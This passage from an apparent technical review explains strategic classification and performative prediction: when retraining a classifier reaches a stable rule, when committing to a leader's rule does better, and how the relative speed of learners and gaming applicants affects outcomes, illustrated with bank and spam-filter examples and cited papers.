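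Sahoo and Wager prove that there is exactly one equilibrium threshold if the variance of the luck is above 1/(α√(2πe)), where α measures how steeply the cost of raising a score increases. If applicants differ, α is the value for those whose costs increase most slowly. If the variance is more than twice that limit, the threshold also converges to its equilibrium. In the example α is 0.2, so the standard deviation must be above 1.10 for a single equilibrium and above 1.56 for convergence. Between the two, an equilibrium exists but the theorem does not guarantee that the college will reach it. These results assume a very large number of applicants. With fewer, the threshold keeps fluctuating around the equilibrium because the applicants are different each year.

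Adding applicants does not destabilise the college, because the admission threshold responds to a weighted average of their reactions, which does not grow with their number. In Theocharis's market the firms' reactions add up, so adding firms destabilised it. The theorem covers only the threshold. A college that also refitted its weights every year would add a second source of instability.

*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) considers a more general case in which agents' manipulations affect one another. The learner publishes a rule, and the agents then play a game among themselves. Under certain assumptions, this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium in which nobody acts at random, and a computer can find it efficiently. Each rule then leads to one predictable set of data. Because the learner commits to its rule in advance, the result does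 not show whether retraining would settle.

### Several learners

Banks and colleges usually share applicants with other institutions, so each institution's rule affects the data the others see. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study several learners who retrain at the same time. They look for a combination of rules in which each rule is optimal on the data the rules jointly produce. They show that exactly one such combination exists, and that retraining reaches it, if the losses are smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly.

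The proof for a single learner suggests how strong the response can be. Suppose each learner's loss depends on the other rules only through the data. If all the rules together move by some distance, learner i's data move by at most εᵢ times that distance, and its refit moves by at most εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ times that distance. The combined movement of all the refits therefore shrinks if

√(Σ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1

For n identical learners, εβ/γ must be below 1/√n. Four learners can tolerate only half the sensitivity that one can.

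Narang and colleagues give the example of several map services that forecast the same traffic. In the milder traffic model, where each extra minute of forecast shortens the trip by half a minute, a single service's forecast settles if the service keeps correcting it. Suppose a second service has as much influence on drivers as the first. If both forecast 40 minutes, the trip takes 30. If both then forecast 30, it takes 40, and their forecasts alternate between the two forever, even though the trip would take 35 minutes if both forecast 35. With a third such service, the swings grow.

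Having several services resembles Theocharis's market because their influences add up. Adding services matters only if it increases their total influence. If the new services only take users from the first one, the total stays the same and the forecasts still settle.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that this influence, when strong enough, can produce chaos instead of a regular cycle. Its example is hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. Each learner has an influence λᵢ, such as a fund's capital, and L is the sum of these influences. The learners predict an outcome from two features, using weights that must be positive and add up to 1.

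The learners do not refit their rules from scratch. In each round they shift some weight towards the feature that would reduce their error, and a learning rate η sets the size of the shift. If they all start with the same rule, one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. In Piliouras and Yu's numerical case, the next weight is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(α(p − 0.7))), where α = 20η(1 + L)

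The only stable rule has p = 0.7, whatever the total influence. When p is above 0.7, the exponential is greater than 1 and the weight falls. The weight rises when p is below 0.7. Retraining settles only if this correction doesn't overshoot too far. Near 0.7, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.21α. With η = 0.05 and L = 4, this factor is −0.05, so the deviation almost disappears in one round. Once L passes about 8.5, the factor is below −1 and deviations grow.

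At L = 14 the factor is −2.15. If the weight starts at 0.2, it then goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.59. It keeps jumping across 0.7 without settling into a pattern.

Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed learning rate, the process becomes chaotic once the total influence is large enough. Chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again. A tiny error in measuring today's weight therefore makes long-range forecasts of it useless. Either a single learner or many together can cause this chaos if their total influence is large enough. Researchers had already found the same kind of chaos in Cournot games.

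This model always has exactly one stable rule, but the learners fail to reach it. Piliouras and Yu also prove that, under some technical conditions, a low enough learning rate leads to the stable rule for any fixed amount of influence. Full retraining would do worse than small steps because it multiplies each deviation by −L until the weight reaches the edge of its range. At L = 14, the weight would alternate between 0 and 1.

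In this model the rules affect the outcomes, as when trading moves a price, but not the features. The proof of chaos therefore does not cover loan applicants who change their data to suit several banks.

### Learners that label their own data

A bank that retrains its model needs to know which borrowers repaid, and that can take years. It can avoid the wait by letting the current model label new applicants and fitting the next model to those labels. A model makes no mistakes on labels it produced, so if the bank uses no other labels, every model is stable and retraining won't correct a bad one.

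When applicants are strategic, the rule can also drift. In the bank example, scores run from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and every applicant can add up to 2 points. The bank's model labels everyone at 5 or above as good and everyone below 3 as bad, and nobody scores in between. Any threshold in the gap fits these labels perfectly. Some methods, including the support vector machine, put the boundary in the middle of the gap, which lowers the threshold to 4.

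Applicants with natural scores from 2 to 4 now move to 4, and the threshold then falls to 3 and then 2. The share of applicants accepted rises from 70% to 80%, then 90%, then 100%, although only half of them will repay. If everyone were honest, there would be no gap and the threshold would stay at 5.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a more general setting, where people label some of the data and the learner's model labels the rest. As retraining continues, agents become increasingly likely to be accepted, while the share who are qualified may fall. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the acceptance rate and the qualified share both changed more when agents were strategic.

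The share of qualified people can change only if agents' efforts affect their true qualifications. Suppose the bank's applicants really improve, so that someone who moves from 3 to 5 becomes as likely to repay as anyone at 5. With a threshold of 5, this raises the share of applicants who will repay from 50% to 52%. The share stays at 52% as the threshold falls to 2. By then the model has labelled every applicant as good, so the next rule accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to improve, and the share returns to 50%.

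In the original example, where applicants only game their scores, the threshold would not fall if the bank saw enough true outcomes. At a threshold of 4, only 30% of the applicants in the spike repay, so a bank that saw this would raise its threshold.

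## How good is the stable rule compared with one chosen in advance?

A stable rule is the best rule for the data it brings about, but the learner might do better with a different rule and the data that rule would bring about. Retraining can't find that other rule, because the learner fits its latest data without accounting for its own effect on them. A learner that chooses its rule in advance, anticipating the agents' response, can do better.

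### What the savings bank gives up

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse the model behind the savings example, in which applicants borrow money to look richer. Suppose the bank applies a rule with slope s to data that applicants produced under slope r, and chooses the best intercept. Its average squared error, apart from the noise that no rule can remove, is

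(1 − s)² + vs²r²

where v is the variance of applicants' ability to borrow. The first term is the loss from giving genuine savings too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding borrowed money. A retraining bank holds r at its last slope and looks for the best s. But once applicants have responded to the new rule, r equals s and the loss is (1 − s)² + vs⁴. The leader's optimum is the slope that minimises this second expression.

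| Rule | Slope if v = 1 | Avoidable loss | Slope if v = 8 | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable rule | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.418 | 0.582 |
| Leader's optimum | 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.542 |

Suppose v = 1 and the bank has settled on a slope of 0.682. If it lowers the slope to 0.590, its loss on the existing data rises from 0.318 to 0.330, so refitting would never lead it to make this change. But applicants then borrow less, and the loss falls to 0.289. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces loss by fitting the rule to the current data, from steering, which reduces it by moving the data to where prediction is easier.

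The stable slope minimizes the loss on the existing data, so a small step away from it barely raises that loss. Cutting the slope by 0.01 raises the loss on that data by about 0.0001, but lowers the loss by 0.006 once applicants have responded. Frankel and Kartik prove that the leader's optimal slope is below every positive stable slope in this model, even when the ability to borrow is correlated with savings.

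A higher slope makes borrowing more harmful because the bank gives more weight to money that applicants have already borrowed, and because applicants borrow more. In this example the two effects are equally large, but a retraining bank accounts for only the first. The stable slope therefore solves vs³ + s = 1, while the leader's optimum solves 2vs³ + s = 1, so the leader chooses the slope that would be stable if applicants' ability to borrow had twice the variance.

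Choosing the rule in advance brings a modest gain. The stable rule's loss is about 10% above the minimum when v = 1 and 7% above it when v = 8. The bank loses much more if retraining never settles. When v = 8, retraining alternates between slopes of 0.854 and 0.146, with losses of about 4.27 and 0.73. The average loss is 2.5, so the bank would do better to ignore savings.

These figures assume the bank always has the right intercept, but in the cycle its intercept is one round out of date. If the average k is 3, the bank overestimates everyone's repayment by about 1.8 when the slope is high and underestimates it by about 0.3 when the slope is low. These errors raise the losses to about 7.5 and 0.83, respectively.

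### Sticking to a rule that the data contradict

A bank that adopts the leader's optimum, a slope of 0.590, will soon see evidence against it, because applicants borrow so little under that rule that a refit would raise the slope to 0.742. If the bank refitted, its loss would at first fall from 0.289 to 0.258. Applicants would then borrow more, and the loss would rise to 0.370 even with a corrected intercept. Further refits would bring the slope back to 0.682.

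To keep the benefit, the bank has to keep using a rule even though another rule would fit the data it produces better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because no other rule does better on the data a stable rule produces. A learner can check that a rule is stable by refitting it on that data, but it has no similar check for the leader's optimum, because data collected under one rule don't generally show how well another would do once agents had responded to it.

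Competition makes this kind of commitment harder. If one bank among many gives savings less weight than the data justify, a rival can use the same data fully and predict better. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a competitive market may produce the stable rule, and that a flatter rule might require government intervention or collusion. They extend the argument to college admissions, where a single college has little influence on how much applicants study for a test. They expect admissions to be less accurate when the college sector is more competitive.

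### When is commitment worth more?

Commitment gains nothing if all applicants are equally able to borrow, because the stable rule then makes the same predictions as a rule fitted to honest data. The gain can be very large if the people with the weakest natural features are the best at manipulating them. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since those who cut corners on quality may also be more willing to pay for fake reviews.

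Suppose the correlation between savings and k is −0.99, and k has a standard deviation of 0.26. The only stable slope is then 3.55. At that slope, applicants with low savings borrow enough to close about 91% of the gap between them and richer applicants, so the bank has to magnify the small differences that remain. Those differences predict repayment poorly, and the avoidable loss is 0.69. At the leader's optimum, borrowing closes only 41% of the gap. The slope of 1.6 almost makes up for this, and the avoidable loss is 0.012.

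The leader can also do better by relying more on manipulable data than the stable rule does. A college may value the ability to prepare for a test, because that skill could help students in later courses. Frankel and Kartik let the learner predict a weighted mixture of natural ability and gaming ability, with the two uncorrelated. On the scale of the savings example, the leader's optimum is above the stable slope once gaming ability gets more than 38% of the weight. A steeper slope then encourages the behavior the college wants to measure. The same can happen if a firm benefits directly from the extra effort, as when employees work harder on a project their employer uses to assess them.

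### Spam filters that move first

Machine-learning researchers had turned to leader models earlier, partly because the simultaneous game relies on strong assumptions about the spammer. A filter from that game is a safe choice only if the spammer also plays the equilibrium and knows nothing about the filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that a spammer who can probe the filter violates the second condition, so in their model the learner publishes its filter first.

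Choosing the rule in advance solves the problem of several equilibria, provided the spammer sees the rule. In the example with one spam message and three equilibria, a learner that moves first would give sales talk a weight of about 1.24. The spammer has exactly one best response to that weight, which leaves the learner with a loss of about 0.001, the same as in the best of the three equilibria.

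Brückner and Scheffer solved two main versions. In the simpler one, the senders' loss rises linearly with the filter's score, so they lower every message's score by the same amount, κ. The learner's problem then becomes a support vector machine with uneven margins, which tries to place spam at least 1 + κ beyond the boundary and genuine mail at least 1 − κ on the other side. The other version uses the logistic curve from the simultaneous game.

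They tested these filters on the same four email collections, again over 20 periods each. The logistic version was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of the 80 periods and worse in 5. It was better than the Nash filter of 2009 in 16 periods and worse in 14. The simpler version was better than the Nash filter in 17 periods and worse in 33.

These results don't show that moving first helps against spammers, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. A leader gains by changing what the other side does, and these results come from recorded mail, which doesn't change when the filter does.

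Finding the best rule is also harder to compute than refitting, because the learner has to work out the spammer's best response to every filter it considers. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) covers an easier special case, in which the learner and the data provider both minimise squared errors. The two-level problem then reduces to a single-level one, and a computer can find its best solution efficiently.

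### Raising the bar

For yes-or-no decisions, leading often means setting a higher threshold. In the bank example, scores run from 0 to 10 and applicants can add up to 2 points. Retraining stops at a threshold of 6, which lets in applicants with natural scores of 4 or more. A leader sets the threshold at 7, which only applicants with natural scores of at least 5 can reach. The bank then makes mistakes on 25% of applicants, the same as if everyone were honest, compared with 26% at a threshold of 6.

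A threshold of 7 is one of this bank's many stable rules, but retraining from honest data never gets that far.

*Strategic Classification* shows that the learner can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible payoff if manipulation costs are separable. In the simplest case, each set of features has a score, and the cost of moving to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. The only relevant difference between agents is then the score of their original features, and the best rule sets a minimum score. For general costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard.

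Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, if one student has high grades and low test scores, and another has the reverse, one of them must be able to acquire the other's record at no cost. The paper instead allows costs that depend on the distance between the two records, and lets agents want different decisions.

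A higher threshold can also be hard on qualified applicants. At 7, everyone with a natural score between 5 and 7 has to spend money to get a loan that an honest population would have received without spending anything. The total effort is the same as at 6, but all of it comes from people the bank wanted to accept. The leader's optimum is best only by the learner's own measure of loss, and Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that more conservative boundaries of this sort benefit the institution but make other people worse off.

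### Getting everyone to manipulate

Frankel and Kartik's leader improves the data by discouraging manipulation. The learner can also gain by getting everyone to manipulate equally, because differences in manipulation spoil the data. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study borrowers who can inflate a financial measure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. The private cost of inflating it differs from borrower to borrower.

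In a variation on the savings example, applicants can borrow either 1 or nothing, and their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.05. Borrowing raises the prediction by the slope s, so everyone with a cost below s borrows. Retraining settles at a slope of 0.88, where 84% of applicants borrow and the avoidable loss is 0.119. If the bank instead raises the slope to 1.05, everyone borrows. The bank can then lower its intercept to offset the borrowed savings, and the avoidable loss falls to 0.0025. The remaining loss comes from the slope being slightly above 1.

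If costs range up to 2, getting everyone to borrow would take a slope of 2, which would exaggerate real differences in savings far too much. The leader instead lowers the slope from the stable value of 0.81 to 0.78 and gains very little. Gamba and Hennessy find the same division in their credit model. The leader chooses a slope below the true one when the true measure is only weakly related to repayment, and most borrowers leave the measure alone. When the relationship is strong, the leader sets the slope above the true one so that everyone inflates the measure.

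In the numerical examples with quadratic costs, where borrowers choose how much to manipulate, the leader's rule and the Nash rule are almost identical. This is probably weak evidence about quadratic costs in general, because the examples give every borrower the same cost parameter, which removes most of the variation that makes commitment valuable in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### Effort that changes nothing

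When all agents face the same known costs of manipulating their data, the learner can cancel the effect of manipulation with a simple formula. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a learner who fits a rule to honest historical data and will apply it to future agents. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, but in this model the learner can predict the breakdown well enough to correct for it in advance.

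Suppose changing a feature by an amount a lowers an agent's utility by ca²/2, and the rule gives that feature a weight b. Each agent then changes the feature by b/c, which raises the prediction by b²/c. The learner keeps the weights from the honest data and lowers the intercept by the total increase across features. With weights of 2 and 1 and c = 4, agents add 0.5 to the first feature and 0.25 to the second, and the learner subtracts 1.25 from everyone's prediction.

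Each agent gives up 0.625 to manipulate, yet receives the same prediction as if everyone had been honest. An agent who stopped while the others continued would regain 0.625 but lose 1.25, so nobody stops.

If the cost depends on the percentage change in a feature, agents with larger values manipulate more, so the learner has to lower the weight instead of the intercept. When c = 4, the learner can reproduce an honest weight of 2 by publishing the weight b that solves b + b²/4 = 2, which is about 1.46. Agents then inflate the feature by about 37%, and 1.46 × 1.37 is about 2.

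This correction can fail for a feature that counts against people, such as debt. Agents hide more of it as its weight becomes more negative, so with c = 4 no published weight can reproduce an honest weight below −1.

A learner that cares only about accuracy has no reason to reduce the wasted effort. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who also counted the agents' costs would shrink the weights further than the learner does. Averaging several models also reduces the waste, because costs rise with the square of each weight. If two models each use a single, different feature with a weight of 2, their average gives each feature a weight of 1, and agents spend half as much as under either model.

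Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a more general method, which calculates how the people in the historical data would have manipulated their features under each candidate rule and chooses the rule that does best on the altered data. An experiment in Kenya tested a rule based on the same idea with real users. The calculation is accurate only if the model of how people respond is accurate.

### What if the learner misjudges the response?

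The main objection to leading is that the learner has to know how agents will respond to rules it has never used. A learner that retrains doesn't need to know the adversary's costs or possible actions, whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that Brückner and Scheffer's leader has perfect information about both.

The savings bank has to know v to find its optimum, but if the true value is 1, any guess between about 0.5 and 2.2 lets it do better than the stable rule. It can also work out v by retraining once. If the slope falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first refit, v is 1. This inference holds only if the rest of the model is right, including the assumption that applicants borrow in proportion to the slope.

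In other cases a small error makes the rule no better than chance. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a natural score of 4.9 and never repay, and the other half have 5.1 and always repay. The bank thinks applicants can add 2 points, so it sets a threshold of 7. If they can really add 2.2, everyone gets a loan. If they can add only 1.8, nobody does. The bank is wrong about half of its applicants in both cases.

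Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that such failures are possible for a broad class of costs, however small the error. They study a learner that gets only one chance to choose a rule, as a government might when it sets the rules for a public programme. They propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over a range of possible costs, and give efficient methods for finding it.

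How much this helps depends on the population. If the two groups had natural scores of 4 and 6, a threshold of 7 would separate them whether applicants could add 1 point, 2.9 points, or any amount in between. If the scores were 4.9 and 5.1, no single threshold would separate the groups both when applicants could add 1.8 points and when they could add 2.2, so the bank would need another feature.

### Learning to lead by trial and error

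A learner that can change its rule many times may not need to know the costs in advance. The savings bank could try a slope of 0.59, wait for applicants to respond, and compare its loss with the loss at 0.682. It would still use only past data, but it would judge each rule by the loss that followed rather than by how well the rule fitted earlier data.

This can take a lot of data. If the noise in repayment is roughly normal with variance 1, the bank needs about 8,000 applicants under each rule before chance variation in the comparison is as small as the difference between 0.318 and 0.289. To detect the benefit of lowering the slope by 0.01, it needs almost 200,000.

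*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews the standard model of repeated learning against strategic agents. In each round, the learner announces a rule, an agent sees it and submits the features that serve them best, and the learner then sees those features and the correct label. The sequence of agents can be arbitrary, so the learner can't rely on later agents resembling earlier ones.

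Researchers judge the learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Ordinary regret tests that fixed rule on the data agents actually submitted. Stackelberg regret tests it on the data they would have submitted in response to it. If L(s, r) is the loss of rule s on data produced under rule r, and the learner uses rules s₁, s₂ and so on, then

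- ordinary regret = Σ L(sₜ, sₜ) − the smallest possible Σ L(s, sₜ)
- Stackelberg regret = Σ L(sₜ, sₜ) − the smallest possible Σ L(s, s)

where the second sum in each line uses the same s in every round. A learner is doing well if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, by Dong and colleagues, gives a method that achieves this for Stackelberg regret without knowing the agents' costs or true features. It works for a broad family of costs under which the learner's loss, after agents respond, is convex in its rule. Convexity lets the learner improve the rule through small experiments without getting stuck at a poor one.

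Yes-or-no rules usually break this condition, because agents who can just reach the threshold give up when it rises a little. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) gives a method for such rules and proves that its Stackelberg regret is close to the lowest any method could guarantee. The learner has to know the agents' costs, but not their true features.

That knowledge lets the learner test many rules at once. If the bank knows that applicants can add at most 2 points, an applicant who submits a score of 4 under a threshold of 7 must have a natural score of 4, and would have met any threshold up to 6. An applicant who submits exactly 7 has a natural score between 5 and 7. That applicant would have met any lower threshold, but the bank can't tell whether they would have met one between 7 and 9.

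Chen and colleagues also show that the two kinds of regret can conflict. In the worst case, a learner whose ordinary regret per round vanishes has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the reverse can also happen. The savings bank has the same conflict. If v = 1 and the bank keeps its slope at 0.682, its ordinary regret is zero, because no other slope would have done better on the same data, but it loses 0.028 more per round than it would at the leader's optimum. If it keeps its slope at that optimum, 0.590, its Stackelberg regret is zero, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.031 per round.

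Many standard online learning methods guarantee low ordinary regret. When agents are strategic, this guarantee may only mean that the learner has adapted well to data that its own choices helped degrade.

### When a simpler model does better

In ordinary machine learning, a wider choice of rules can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the learner has enough data. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a wider choice can raise the learner's loss when the learner and its environment end up in a Nash equilibrium. They compare this effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic for everyone.

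Suppose the savings bank can't use a slope above 0.590, and v = 1. Each refit now gives 0.742, but the bank has to stop at 0.590, so that is its stable slope, and its loss is 0.289. If the bank removes the limit, retraining takes the slope to 0.682 and the loss rises to 0.318. The limit acts as a commitment because the bank can't use the refitted slope even if it wants to.

Handina and Mazumdar prove that a restriction of this kind exists in a large class of games with smooth, convex losses and a single equilibrium. The main condition is that some other pair of actions would reduce the learner's loss without increasing the other side's, which rules out zero-sum games. A learner that leads can't benefit from a restriction either, because it could already choose any of the remaining rules.

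The researchers also built a 50-stage game in which two players learn by trial and error. The learner's equilibrium payoff broadly rose, though not steadily, as its choice of strategies narrowed. They designed the payoffs to produce this effect, so the game shows that the effect can be large but not that it is common.

The proof uses the other side's losses to find the right restriction, but a real learner may not know them. The savings bank can choose a good limit with less information, because when v = 8, any limit between about 0.27 and 0.41 stops the cycle at once and gives the bank a lower loss than the stable rule does.

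## What happens when one side adapts faster than the other?

The basic model gives each side one full response per round, but in practice one side is often much faster. A platform may retrain its spam filter every few hours while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. A bank may keep one scoring rule for years while applicants adapt to it within months. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that relative speed decides who leads. They call a learner proactive if it updates more slowly than the agents and reactive if it updates faster.

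If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by sending whatever emails get past it, which is the usual best response. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and a spammer counts clicks at the end of the week, most of those clicks come after the filter has adapted to the new emails. The spammer then does best by sending the emails that get the most clicks once the filter has retrained on them. The slower side is therefore in the position of the spring owner who commits to an output first.

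### When both sides want the agents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found cases in which the learner does better by following than by leading. In a simple version of their linear model, the learner predicts an outcome from one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in honest data, and the true slope is 1. The agents want high predictions and can all raise the feature by the same amount μ, up to 3, without penalty. If the learner uses a slope s and no intercept, its avoidable squared error is (1 − s)² + s²μ², and manipulation raises each prediction by sμ. The learner's best response to μ is s = 1/(1 + μ²).

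If the learner leads, the agents raise the feature by the full 3 under any positive slope, so the learner's best slope is 0.1. If the agents lead, they anticipate that a larger μ will lower the slope. Their gain is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest when μ = 1.

| | Feature raised by | Slope | Learner's avoidable loss | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

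Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides strictly prefer the agents to lead whenever the limit is above 1, and that the order makes no difference at or below 1. They also prove that in a logistic regression model where only agents with a negative label manipulate, neither side does worse when the agents lead.

In both models, the agents use their whole allowance even when the weights are small, so the learner can't discourage manipulation by lowering the weights. The leader's optimum is then also a stable rule, and the learner gains nothing by leading instead of retraining. The agents can gain by manipulating less than their allowance permits, which also makes the learner's data more informative. The savings bank is different because its applicants borrow less when the slope is lower.

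The linear result also depends on the model having no intercept. With one, the learner could subtract the common increase from every prediction, and neither side would care who led. An intercept can't undo the manipulation in the logistic model, because only some of the agents manipulate.

Zrnic and colleagues simulated the logistic model with 100 data points and one feature, which averaged 2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones. The slower side made 50,000 updates, and the faster side made 200 after each of them. Both sides did clearly better with the agents leading when agents could move the feature by up to 2 and 10% or 50% of cases were positive. If 90% were positive, or if agents could move the feature by only 1, long-run losses were the same whichever side led.

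In a second simulation, with two features, agents incurred a penalty that rose with the square of the change they made. Here the learner could discourage manipulation by lowering its weights, but it still did better by following, and the agents did better by leading. The gap between leading and following shrank when the penalty was larger. There is no proof for this version.

### What the slower side has to learn

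A slow learner leads only if it judges each rule by the loss after agents have responded. In Zrnic and colleagues' method, the learner improves its rule through small experiments, as in Dong and colleagues' method, but waits while the agents adapt to each one. If the loss after the agents' response is convex in the rule, the learner's average loss approaches the loss at the leader's optimum. The bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rules tried, so halving it takes 16 times as many rules. At one rule a day, the 50,000 updates in the simulations would take 137 years.

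The agents don't have to reach their exact best response each time. If they improve by gradient steps and their loss has enough curvature, a fixed number of steps between one rule and the next will do, because they resume from where they last stopped.

When the learner is reactive, the agents have the harder task. The learner only needs an ordinary method, such as gradient descent, that brings it close to its best response before the agents move again. The theorem assumes that the agents have low Stackelberg regret, meaning that their average loss approaches that of their best fixed action, measured after the learner has responded to it. It therefore assumes that agents can learn to lead, and proves that a fast enough learner lets them lead. The result holds in the limit and gives no rate.

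That assumption is hard to satisfy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that standard regret guarantees don't carry over directly to this setting. An agent's possible manipulations depend on its original features, so they vary from round to round, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Zrnic and colleagues also represent all the agents by a single collective action. If the savings bank's applicants acted as one and the bank refitted immediately, they would stop borrowing, because the bank's intercept would cancel their average gain and they would still bear the cost. The slope would return to 1, and the bank would have no avoidable loss. But under a slope of 1, an applicant who borrows k gains k at a cost of k/2, and one application barely affects the refit. Applicants who decide separately would therefore go back to borrowing,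 however slowly they adapt, and the bank would end up at the stable rule.

### Agents who adjust gradually

Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, model both sides in continuous time. The agents gradually move towards features that the classifier is more likely to accept, but incur a penalty for departing from their original distribution. The learner adjusts its classifier in the direction that reduces its current loss. Conger and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough and the loss functions meet certain curvature conditions, then when either side responds instantly, the other converges exponentially fast to a single steady state.

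In Conger and colleagues' simulations, the relative speed of the learner and the agents affected how they reached the final state, but not the state itself. When the agents were faster, many of them quickly crossed the classifier's cutoff, the learner raised it, and some agents moved back. When the learner was faster, the group above the cutoff grew slowly to its final size. At similar speeds, the group overshot its final size, but by less than when the agents were faster. The researchers expect convergence at these intermediate speeds but have not proved it.

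Play ended at the same point because each side was myopic at every speed. To test the effect of commitment, the researchers also simulated a learner that kept its cutoff parameter fixed at 2.2, although 1.5 gave the lowest loss on the initial data. This learner started with a higher loss than the one that kept following its gradient but ended with a lower one, and the agents ended up worse off.

The savings bank can gain in the same way. With v = 1, the leader's optimum has an avoidable loss of 0.168 on honest data, while a slope of 1 has none. Once applicants have responded, any fixed slope between about 0.49 and 0.68 beats retraining, but keeping the slope at 1 gives a loss of 1. The simulation by Conger and colleagues also shows that one well-chosen fixed rule can win, but this doesn't justify keeping an arbitrary rule.

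*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) studies agents who need time to improve their data, such as applicants who take months to build a credit history. In each round, a few randomly chosen agents see the current rule and take a small step towards their best response. The learner then sees one agent's data and adjusts the rule slightly.

Li and Wai prove that the learner still reaches the stable rule if sensitivity is below the usual limit, γ/β, and some further smoothness conditions hold. After k updates, the average squared distance from that rule falls in proportion to 1/k, as it does when agents respond at once. Slower agents weaken the guarantee by a constant factor. The learner's steps shrink over time and the agents' don't, so the learner eventually becomes the slower side even if it updates every round.

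Li and Wai varied how often the agents and the learner adapted in a credit simulator with 18,357 records and three features. Five agents adjusted in each round, so any one agent adjusted about once in 3,700 rounds. They first let the agents make one, two or four rounds of adjustments before each learner update. The extra rounds brought the learner slightly closer to the stable rule for the same amount of data, but the agents had to make more adjustments in total to get it equally close. When the learner instead made several updates per round of agent adjustments, it converged in fewer of those rounds but needed as much data as before.

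Waiting for the agents therefore gained little, but they hardly responded to the rule. Their ε was 0.01, compared with 100 in the experiments where Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that changing the public rule less often worked better.

### When speed decides where the process ends

The relative speed at which the two sides adapt can determine which of several possible resting points they reach. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and many applicants, with strategies that spread when they earn more than average. In one case, 85% of applicants are good. A good loan earns the lender 20, a bad one loses 50, and a loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Moderate lenders accept good applicants as they are, but also accept bad ones who fake their data at a cost of 1. Strict lenders detect the fakes, but accept good applicants only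 if they spend 5 to improve their applications.

The process can end with all lenders strict or all lenders moderate, and bad applicants fake their data in both cases. Lenders earn an average of 17 per applicant when all are strict and 9.5 when all are moderate. Adapting faster than applicants made the worse outcome more likely for lenders. The moderate outcome followed from 30% of starting points when both sides adapted at the same speed, and from 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

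The payoffs explain why. Once all the bad applicants are faking, a moderate lender earns more than a strict one if more than 44% of good applicants refuse to pay for improvements. But good applicants gain by refusing only when more than 90% of lenders are moderate. Lenders that adapt quickly are more likely to become more than 90% moderate before too many good applicants start paying.

Couto and colleagues note that their result differs in part from that of Zrnic and colleagues, whose learner could gain by being faster. In both, however, the agents can gain by being slower. In Couto and colleagues' model, applicants prefer moderate lenders and get them more often when they adapt more slowly than the lenders do, even though nobody plans ahead.

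### How often should a lender retrain?

None of these theorems gives a best retraining interval, which depends on whether the lender is trying to reach a stable rule or the leader's optimum. Frequent retraining can help the lender reach a stable rule. For the savings bank with v = 8, repeated retraining leads to a cycle if applicants respond fully each time. The table gives the slope after each refit when applicants instead move their borrowing only halfway towards its best level each month and the bank refits to the latest month's data.

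| Refit | Bank refits monthly | Every three months | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.699 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.234 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.607 | 0.879 |
| Long run | 0.418 | 0.418 | Alternates between 0.854 and 0.146 |

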